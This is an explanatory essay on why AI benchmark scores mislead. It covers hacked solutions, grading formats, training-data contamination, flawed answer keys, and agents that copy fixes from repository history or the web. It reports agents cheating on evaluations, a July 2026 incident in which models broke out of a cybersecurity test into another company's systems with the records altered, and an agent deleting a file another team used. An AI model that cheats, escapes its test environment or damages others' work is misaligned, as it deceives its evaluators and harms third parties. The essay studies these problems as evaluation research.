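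Ren and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the solutions that the specialists called hacked and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean ones. Those two percentages alone don't show that the rates are lower bounds. If one solution in ten were hacked, the panel would miss about 4 in every 100 solutions and wrongly flag about 15, so its rate would be too high.

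The 17% is probably too high for an ordinary set of solutions, since the sample deliberately included many that an earlier judge had flagged. The low rate on textbook problems shows that the panel does not flag solutions indiscriminately. Correcting the earlier judge's rates for how the researchers drew the sample raised the estimates in all three subjects, which is better evidence for the lower bounds. But these checks cover right and wrong answers together, so the range for credited answers is less clearly a lower bound.

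### Is numerical search a legitimate method?

Mathematicians often search for answers numerically, and Ren and colleagues don't always count this as hacking. They allow it if testing candidates is an accepted method for the problem and the check is conclusive, or if the calculation only confirms a result that the model has already derived.

One of Ren and colleagues' main examples seems to pass this test. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and multiplied sequences of six nearby primes until one product matched. A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves the answer. Ren and colleagues object that it only shows that the candidate fits the given product, but no other candidate could fit. The remaining complaint is that the problem's author wanted another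 method.

Their introductory example, in which a model solves a quadratic equation by trying numbers, has a similar weakness. A quadratic has at most two roots, so a model that finds two numbers satisfying the equation exactly has solved it.

The criticism is much stronger for a problem about the longest closed route through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model presented a formula as a known result, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and then substituted 1,038. A formula can work for three small cases and fail for larger ones, and the model gave no argument that a longer route was impossible.

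Numerical searches and enumerations of candidates together account for about 16% of the hacked solutions in mathematics, 2% in physics and 6% in chemistry. A reader who considers both methods legitimate would therefore still count most of the solutions as hacked. The sorting into categories is rough, but guessed formulas and guessed answers are much more common.

Ren and colleagues also told three models to give a rigorous derivation or admit that they could not. Under the strictest version of this instruction, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of solutions that were both right and not hacked fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from hacked solutions.

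On competition mathematics, however, one version of the instruction raised the share of correct, unhacked solutions from 51.9% to 56.2%. The models had apparently been taking shortcuts on some problems they could solve properly. A hacked solution is poor evidence that a model has the capability, but it does not show that the model lacks it.

### Right answers in the wrong form

Formats can also make scores too low. A program that grades responses first has to find the answer, and researchers treat badly formatted responses differently. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) gave models nine kinds of puzzle and failed any response with a formatting error, such as a missing field. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) filtered out responses that did not follow the requested format. *Tool Use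 Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) used a parser designed to extract answers even from responses that did not follow the requested layout.

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems but formats 20 of its answers incorrectly, and right and wrong answers are equally likely to be misformatted. Strict grading then gives 64%, while a parser that recovers every answer gives 80%. Dropping the 20 misformatted answers also gives 80%, because 64 of the remaining 80 are right. But if the 20 misformatted answers are exactly the wrong ones, dropping them gives 100%.

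Strict grading makes sense if the output has to feed another program, where a missing bracket would cause a failure, but less sense if the benchmark is meant to measure reasoning. Researchers can check how much strict grading affects scores by regrading the same responses with a more tolerant parser or by hand.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

An argument about answer formats reached the newspapers in June 2025. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, on four puzzles that the researchers could make larger. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the lists.

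Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but models began to fail at about eight, which take 255. On all four puzzles, accuracy fell to near zero beyond some size. Near that size, the models also began to write less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked generalisable reasoning beyond a certain complexity. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* presented the results as further evidence that such models do not reason reliably beyond the kinds of problem they have learned from.

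*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the test. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Six or more pairs cannot all get across in a boat that holds three people. The Apple team included such cases, so models failed them whatever they answered.

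Lawsen's other main objection was that the required answers could be too long. Models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and each move takes about ten. A full solution for 13 disks would therefore need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that the Apple team allowed. Models may also cut a long list short even when the limit doesn't require it, and one model explicitly did so in someone else's replication. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, rather than a list of moves, the models usually succeeded, although there were few trials.

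Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised version that dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But they pointed out that most failures had started well below those sizes. Writing out the eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, and models typically made their first wrong move around move 40, long before the end of the list. In River Crossing, models were already failing with three pairs, which need 11 moves.

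Later tests partly supported each side. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, so that no single response had to be long. The model still struggled at about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested up to eight disks and found no truncated responses, so output limits cannot explain the failures at that size. But on solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of pairs was clearly a poor measure of difficulty.

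Lawsen's program test does not settle the matter either, because a model may be able to reproduce the widely published algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi without being able to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues compare their ban on tools to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. The ban is reasonable if the test is meant to measure exact step-by-step execution, but "reasoning" covers much more than that.

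The sudden collapse is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the puzzle with probability *p* raised to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1. The table shows this probability for two values of *p*.

| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
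| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | below 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

In the third column, success drops from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight, although the model is just as accurate on each move. Utsho and colleagues argue that accuracy should decline gradually if a model is genuinely reasoning, and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. Yet they use the same formula, which predicts a steep decline for any solver that makes occasional mistakes. Mistakes in execution would also explain why supplying the method did not help. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), models received an explicit algorithm for a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled labels, and their accuracy still collapsed as the number of requested moves grew.

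### What have later models done?

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. The system called a language model separately for each step and chose the next move using a vote across several responses. This shows that models can carry out the procedure reliably with enough error correction, but not that a model could write the whole solution in a single response.

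Voting works only if the model is usually right. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that errors in Checkers Jumping, another of the Apple puzzles, cluster at a few positions where a model repeats the same mistake. They had the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed. With this method and the solution strategy, but no other tools, GPT-5.2 solved puzzles with 13 to 17 checkers on each side in 80% to 100% of runs. The largest takes 323 moves. The models in Apple's study had collapsed at about four checkers on each side, or 24 moves, even when given the strategy.

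Long calculations in a single response remained difficult for models in 2026. Koplow and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 the first part of a hidden logical formula and 32 rows of data, and asked for the next term. Without running code, the models got 10 out of 10 and 6 out of 10 right when given 15 terms, but each got 3 out of 100 when they had to take 127 terms into account. When they could run code, they got 50 out of 50 and 49 out of 50.

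The weakness the Apple team found was therefore real and still present. But a test that bans code is weak evidence of how a model will perform when it can write and run a program.

### What does it cost to grade a whole solution?

When a benchmark requires a full proof, graders can reject a guessed answer and give partial credit to a sound argument with a small mistake at the end. Ren and colleagues cite studies in which experts graded proofs for competition problems and found invalid arguments from models that were good at producing final answers.

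Grading proofs takes far more expert time than checking answers, and fewer people can do it as the problems get harder. Graders in Chandak and colleagues' study spent more than a minute per response comparing a short answer with the reference. If a specialist needed half an hour to assess a full solution, grading the 3,528 solutions in Ren and colleagues' main analysis once each would take 1,764 hours, or about 44 working weeks.

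Language models are cheaper graders, but they make mistakes, and checking each step is not enough to detect hacking. When Ren and colleagues had a model look for incorrect steps, it passed 14.7% of the hacked solutions and flagged 53.0% of the clean ones. Such a check may pass a solution hacked by numerical search because no step is incorrect, and may flag an honest derivation for a harmless slip.

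In mathematics, some benchmarks use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This makes grading easy and reliable once someone has translated the problem correctly into Lean. But a model that can prove a theorem only in ordinary mathematical prose gets no credit.

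## Could the model have seen or looked up the answers?

Even a complete and correct solution is weak evidence of a capability if the model has seen it before. A solution can reach a model through its training data, which is called contamination, or during the test, such as when the model can search the web. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) explain in *Benchmark Contamination* that the two routes need different checks. A model's training data is the same whoever tests it, but what it can look up depends on how each tester sets up the run, so a benchmark's developers cannot rule out leakage during the test for everyone who uses it.

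Test items can be contaminated even if they are kept secret. If doctors write a private test based on published case reports, a model trained on those reports can recall the diagnoses even if nobody leaks the questions. A forecasting question becomes a memory test for any model whose training data includes news of the outcome. And a model trained on thousands of similar problems may solve a new one by following a familiar pattern. Angulo and colleagues count each of these as contamination only if it lets the model bypass the capability that the benchmark claims to measure.

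### Signs of the test in the training data

Developers can search their training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test and delete the matching documents. This catches exact copies but can miss translations and paraphrases. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which such filters missed reworded test items, and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on those items reached the level of GPT-4.

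Outsiders usually cannot see the training data, so they rely on weaker evidence. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy, 2026) checked 513 MMLU questions for text overlap and classed 13.8% as contaminated. That figure covers six models with different training data, so it describes how exposed the questions are, not what any one model learned. Philosophy had the highest rate of any subject, 66.7%, but that probably rests on about nine questions. Exposure also doesn't necessarily raise scores much. In the BenchMarker study, models averaged 81% on items that the toolkit found online and 76% on the others, and a difference in difficulty could explain that gap.

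Some developers put a marker string, a long random code that would not occur by chance, in every file of a benchmark. AI companies can then exclude documents that contain it from training, and auditors can test whether a model can reproduce it. If it can, the model has almost certainly trained on some text containing the marker, though perhaps not on the answers. Failure to reproduce the marker doesn't rule out contamination, because the model may have trained on copies without it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that new benchmarks quickly spread to other repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets. A question pasted into a forum may well arrive without its marker.

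An auditor can also give a model the first half of an item and ask for the rest. If the model supplies the exact wording of an unusual sentence, it has very likely trained on that sentence. But a model can learn an answer without being able to recite the question, and any fluent model can complete a predictable sentence.

Statistical versions of this test compare the probability a model assigns to an item's text with the probability it assigns to similar text it has not seen. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that the right threshold for this comparison can change with the model family and how a model splits text into tokens. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), detection methods solved only 201 of 335 test problems, and none could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a model had trained on. Knowing which part matters because many benchmarks, including GSM8K, come with a training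 portion that developers may legitimately use.

An auditor who knows when a model's training data ends can also compare its accuracy on items from before and after that date. Suppose a model gets 80% of the older items right and 60% of the newer ones. Contamination could explain the drop, but the newer items may also be harder. An older model, whose training ended before anyone wrote either set, can help separate these explanations. If it scores 50% on the older items and 45% on the newer ones, difficulty probably accounts for roughly 5 of the 20 points. This method can still miss contamination in new items that follow old patterns or use old source material.

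### GSM1k, a second version of GSM8K

An auditor can avoid these difficulties by writing a new test that closely resembles the old one. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K with a new test called GSM1k.

Human workers wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models, aiming to match GSM8K's mix of solution lengths. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded any problem whose answers differed. After a further quality audit, the team chose 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's, since models tend to make more mistakes with large numbers.

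The comparison is fair only if the two tests are equally hard, so Zhang and colleagues checked this. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem identified the GSM1k problem 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems, which suggests that the GSM1k problems were, if anything, slightly easier. Two language models released before GSM8K or trained only on data from before it also each scored about the same on both tests.

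Other models did worse on the new test, by up to 8%. Nearly all versions of Phi and Mistral, two families of mostly small models, scored lower. The gap also tended to be larger for models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This supports the view that some models had partly memorised GSM8K, although it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

But these models had not just memorised answers. Phi-2's GSM8K score overstated its ability, and its score dropped by 6% on the new problems. It still solved more than half of them, though it had certainly never seen any of them before.

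The strongest models of the time, including the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models, showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have seen the test but also been able to solve new problems of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. If they are right, equal scores on old and new items show that seeing the old ones made little difference to the score, not that the model never saw them.

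### GSM-Symbolic: new names and numbers

Writing a thousand new problems by hand is expensive. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) instead turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates for *GSM-Symbolic*. In the problem about Natalia's clips, for example, a template could replace "Natalia" with any name and 48 with any even number, so that half of it is still a whole number. They generated 50 variants of each problem and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems.

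Twenty-one of the models scored higher on the original 100 problems than they typically did on the variants. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and larger for several small models. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also hypothesised that current language models could not reason logically and were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

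They also pointed to the variation between sets of variants. Each set contained one version of each of the 100 problems, and Gemma2-9B's accuracy differed by more than 12 points between its best and worst sets, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Chance alone could produce gaps this large. If a model has an 85% chance of solving each of 100 items, independently, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 points. Across 50 such sets, the best and worst would typically differ by about 16 points. The spread shows that the models were not fully reliable on these problems, but not that they were unusually sensitive to particular names or numbers.

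In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the main experiment with 20 of the original models. Their statistical model accounted for differences in difficulty between problems and for the difficulty shared by all 50 variants of a problem. Only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant change in accuracy.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. After a correction for this difference, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. For Phi-2, it also disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the calculation, which suggests trouble with arithmetic more than with reasoning. For two other models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation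 than reliance on learned patterns.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that a model was unaffected, because a small drop is hard to detect with only 100 original problems. Most models did better on the originals, but that doesn't make up for the small sample, because they all answered the same 100 problems. If those problems were slightly easier than their variants, most models would have done better on them even without having trained on them.

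In another experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. This shows that the models were easily distracted, which is a different weakness from having seen the test.

Newer models handle some of these changes better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at several strengths, to the same 100 problems. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, performed far worse with distracting context added, and changes in wording and format had little effect on the stronger models.

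However, *GSM-SEM* (2026) changed the stories more thoroughly, and accuracy fell significantly in all 14 model settings, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 models. The drops were larger when the new story was less like the original, even when the numbers and calculations stayed the same. This could be because the models were familiar with GSM8K or because the new stories were harder to follow. A rewritten test can therefore show that a score depends on the original wording without showing why.

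### What GPT-5 got three models to reproduce

Exact reproduction is more direct evidence of contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an automated search for it. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from the public history of Python software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the developers fixed it, and has to change the code to pass tests it isn't shown. The description, the original fix and the tests are all public.

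For each task, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, original fix and tests, and it had 15 turns to try different prompts and adapt them to earlier replies. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the reply had revealed and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". Where the rating was strong, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

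All three models reproduced details they could hardly have guessed. Given a fragment of one task's description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix, including a condition on the password that the fragment did not mention. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed in another task and quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and responded with details of the description and the fix.

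OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a new setting named `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned this setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The model could have learned this from the project's release notes without seeing the benchmark. Keeping SWE-bench Verified private would not have prevented that, because the software and its release notes were public.

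These 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. In the previous six months, the best published score had risen by a similar amount, 6.0 percentage points, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The similarity does not show that contamination caused the rise, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 by happening to choose the right name, and earlier models may have benefited from contamination too.

A model that can reproduce some items must have trained on them or on closely related text, but this does not show how much of its score depends on that training. Suppose a model can recite the fixes for 50 of the 500 tasks and passes all 50. Contamination adds 2 percentage points to its score if it could have solved 40 of them anyway, and 10 points if it could have solved none. The model may also have trained on tasks it cannot recite, so failing to extract a fix in 15 turns does not show that the other 450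 are uncontaminated.

To measure how much exposure raises scores, researchers would have to compare a model's results on tasks it had seen with its results on equally hard tasks it had not seen. OpenAI reported evidence that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen, but did not say how much this added to their scores. Its conclusion that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure is therefore plausible but stronger than the published examples can support. OpenAI also found that the benchmark's tests rejected many correct solutions. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same probe found fewer and milder cases of exposure and no model reproduced a complete fix.

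### Solutions within reach

An audit by the company Datacurve found that SWE-Bench Pro came with its full code history, including the reference solutions, VentureBeat reported in May 2026. A code repository stores earlier versions of a project and a record of every change. To make a task from an old bug, a benchmark's developers rewind the project to just before someone fixed it. If they leave the later history in place, the repository still contains the fix.

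*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, also describes agents finding fixes in the code's history or downloading corrected code. The organisation hid the history until grading and blocked access to the main site that hosts the code, but warned that stronger models might find other ways to get the fixes.

In mid-June 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents because some models had copied solutions from the repository history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm replaced it with Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark. After the switch, OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points on the index. This increase does not show how much copying had affected the scores, because the two benchmarks also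 contain different tasks.

Web access also lets models look up answers during a test. NIST searched the records of its agent tests in late 2025 and checked the successful cases by hand. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions in which agents have to find a secret string. Competitors had posted solutions to many of these tasks online, and GPT-5 succeeded by finding such material in three instances and the older o3 in one. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 succeeded twice after looking up a newer version of the code, and none of the other four models did so.

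NIST found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks but that attempts were much more common. Its search tool could miss cases, and its figures cover only models from 2025 and earlier. Still, they suggest that a score isn't necessarily worthless just because the model could reach the answers. If the two cases of cheating found for o3 were the only ones, they raised its score by at most 0.4 percentage points.

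Answers can leak during a test even if the benchmark came out after the model's training ended. Such a leak may leave better evidence than contamination does, because testers can read the record of what the agent searched for and opened. Testers can also cut off the network, but this is not always enough. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into another company's systems. The operator had deliberately relaxed the test's safety settings. The operator's first account and an independent investigation disagree on whether the break-in reached an answer key. The investigation also found that the records had been altered, so testers cannot rely only on an agent's records to show that it stayed inside the test.

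### Exposed, used and credited

An agent may open a file that contains the answer and then ignore it, or copy an answer that the grader rejects. Neither inflates the score. Before calling a score misleading, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, therefore check that the test exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. The exception is when a faulty grader gives credit to an empty submission, which makes the score misleading even though the agent exploited nothing.

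A method published in July 2026 uses a language model as a judge. The judge receives the rules of the test and selected parts of the agent's record, and has to cite specific evidence for each link. A program then checks that the cited evidence exists.

One example is a task about sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparisons that put any set of numbers in order. Each step compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Three numbers can be sorted by comparing the first and second, then the second and third, then the first and second again. Finding a network with as few comparisons as possible becomes very hard as the number of items to sort grows.

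The agent had to find an efficient network for a longer list. The task description referred to a publicly documented solution with 60 comparisons. The agent submitted that same design, and its record contained no search for a network of its own, so it had used the published answer. The grader gave it the full reward of 1.0. Shao and colleagues concluded that the score was misleading.

That conclusion depends on what the task is supposed to measure. An engineer who needs a sorting network should look up the best one, so the score is good evidence that an agent can deliver a working design, but poor evidence that it can discover one.

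Shao and colleagues measure the inflation of a score by the gap

*G* = *S*<sub>exploit</sub> − *S*<sub>intended</sub>

where *S*<sub>exploit</sub> is the score with the shortcut and *S*<sub>intended</sub> is the score on the same task without it. For the sorting network, *S*<sub>exploit</sub> is 1.0, but nobody ran the task without the published solution, so *G* is unknown. If the agent would have earned 0.7 by its own efforts, *G* would be 0.3. If it would have found an equally good network, *G* would be zero, although all three links would still be present.

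In five cases with a comparison, the gap *G* ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. These cases illustrate how bad the problem can be and are not averages for whole benchmarks. Some involved other flaws, and the gap of 1.00 came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission. The gap of 0.447 came from Frontier Science, a benchmark of research tasks on which agents often found the source paper and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the paper averaged 0.850, and the others averaged 0.403. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that blocked access to the paper, because the runs that matched it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

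Of 960 Frontier Science runs, 494 passed, and the judge found misleading scores in 331 of those passes (67.0%). In a check against human labels, the judge caught 29 of 38 runs in which the model had copied from the source, and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 in which it had derived the answer itself.

For five of the other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, Shao and colleagues audited only runs that already looked suspicious, so the published percentages don't measure how common the problem is overall. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge flagged 23 of 106 such runs, or 21.7%. If those 106 had been selected from 500 runs and the other 394 were all clean, the rate across all 500 would be 4.6%.

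### How often do different models cheat?

The same exposed answer will inflate some models' scores more than others', because a model has to find it and use it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows how much models can differ. One of its tests measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

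Among the 20 models tested, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates also differed between models from the same company. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

The earlier formula for free passes and broken items shows what such differences could do to a benchmark. Suppose a solution is within reach on a share *e* of the items, and a model copies it successfully on a fraction *h* of those. The share of free passes, *s*, is then *eh*, and without broken items

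score = *eh* + (1 − *eh*)*p*

Suppose two models can each solve half the items on a benchmark, and solutions are available to copy for 20% of the items. If one model copies the solution on 0.8% of those items and the other on 62.8%, they score 50.1% and 56.3%. The second model appears 6 points better, although the two are equally able.

The tracker's rates cannot be used directly in this formula for a real benchmark, because Gray Swan counts many kinds of misconduct, such as tampering with the scorer or, in one scenario, freeing disk space by deleting a file that another team was using. A model that often does such things may not be equally likely to copy a solution from a repository.

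Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) are more relevant to leaked answers, because the cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations included searching the internet for existing solutions. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results. This range is much narrower than Gray Swan's, but it covers fewer models and only two companies. AISI regards its rates as lower bounds because the language model that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases. The rates also include failed attempts, which don't raise a model's score.

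## Does the grader mark right work right and wrong work wrong?

A model's score depends on the grader even if the model has never seen the answers. A grader can reject correct work, which adds to the share *b* of broken items in the earlier formula, or accept incorrect work, which adds to the share *s* of free passes. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong) gives a simple example of the first mistake, in which the correct answer is 4 and the grader marks "4.00" wrong.

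### Wrong keys in MMLU

One question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, asks which biotic factor could affect how fast a population grows. Biotic factors are the living parts of an environment. The options are a volcanic eruption, melting glaciers, the destruction of the ozone layer and a sudden reduction in animals' food. The answer key gives the ozone layer, which is not alive. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) points out that the right answer is the reduction in food, so a model that chooses it is marked wrong.

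Students helped MMLU's developers collect its questions from free online sources, and some of the benchmark's errors are clerical. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues describe questions for which the source gives B as the answer but MMLU's answer key has C. They also found errors of some kind in 57% of the virology questions they analysed, though virology is only one of MMLU's 57 subjects.

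A preprint of 1 December 2026 by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, found more errors by looking for questions where models disagreed with the answer key. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. MMLU-Redux, the expert review by Gema and colleagues, had already dealt with 34 of these. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, found 29 more wrong keys and left six undecided.

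The key was wrong in all 63 decided cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an option that neither the models nor the key had given. A typical question was how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall. All twelve models answered that only net exports fall, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

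These 69 questions are a highly selected sample, so they do not show that most of MMLU's keys are wrong. The 5,406 questions included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected, and the twelve models' answers all differed from the key on only 34 of those. Adding Yue and Vance's 29 gives 114 known wrong keys, or 2.1% of the questions. The true number is probably higher, because the expert review did not cover every question.

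Correcting the 61 answer keys on which the models were right would raise the scores of all twelve models by about 1.1 percentage points (61/5,406). That hardly matters for a model that scores 60%, but for one that scores 93%, these keys account for about a sixth of its apparent mistakes.

In other benchmarks, ambiguous questions are more common than plainly wrong answer keys. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of 612 medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 answered each question and then judged the key, without seeing other models' answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, re-examined the 136 keys that Claude had flagged and upheld 125 of the flags. Of these, 60 were on questions that had divided the four leading models. Only four of those 60 keys were wrong, and two were out of date. In 15 cases another option was equally defensible, and in 39 the question was ambiguous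 or flawed. Dropping all 125 questions raised each model's accuracy by two to three points.

An item can also have the right key but too little information. CommonsenseQA includes the question "Kramer wrote a self-referential book. What might that book be about?", with the options counter, coffee table, backpack and bedside table. The answer is a coffee table, because in an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, Kramer writes a coffee-table book about coffee tables. Someone who doesn't know the episode could not get that answer from common sense.

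Errors also spread when developers build new benchmarks from old ones. JudgeBench, which tests judge models by having them choose between two responses, took some of its items from MMLU-Pro. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces one of these items to an MMLU-Pro calculus problem with a wrong answer key, which was carried over into JudgeBench. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but the two responses give 198.7 and 202.7. A judge model that solves the problem correctly still has to choose one of these wrong answers.

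Another JudgeBench item began as a four-option virology question in MMLU. MMLU-Pro expanded the questions to ten options and used GPT-4 Turbo to write the new wrong answers. One of the answers added to this question was defensible, which turned a usable question into a disputed one.

### How FrontierMath's error rate went from 5% to 42%

Errors are harder to find when few people can check the answers. FrontierMath consists of original problems written by expert mathematicians, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours. Problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, can take days. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise.

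Mathematicians reviewed every problem before the benchmark came out. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, also arranged second reviews of a random sample and found that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction, which it said was similar to the error rates of other major benchmarks.

The estimate was far too low. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a corrected version and put the share with errors at 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 147 of the original 350. The error rate was 43% in Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% in Tier 4.

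Epoch AI described the errors as small but critical, which may explain why reviewers had missed so many. A reviewer can miss a wrong sign when reading through a long solution, but solving the problem from scratch gives a different number, which reveals the error. Few reviewers can spend days on a single problem, whereas a model can attempt all 350.

All models scored higher on the corrected version, and their ranking was similar. Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. If the grader had marked every correct solution to the 147 faulty problems wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only 58% on the original version. Scores that leveled off just below 58% would have looked like a limit to what the models could do.

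One faulty problem can matter on a small test. The original FrontierMath Tier 4 had 48 private problems, so each was worth about 2 percentage points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes repairs to two problems in January 2026. The first problem had a faulty grader, and regrading the old answers gave credit for it to GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three settings. The second had an error in its statement, so Epoch AI corrected it and reran every model that had scored above 10%. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. Together, the repairs raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score by about 4 percentage points.

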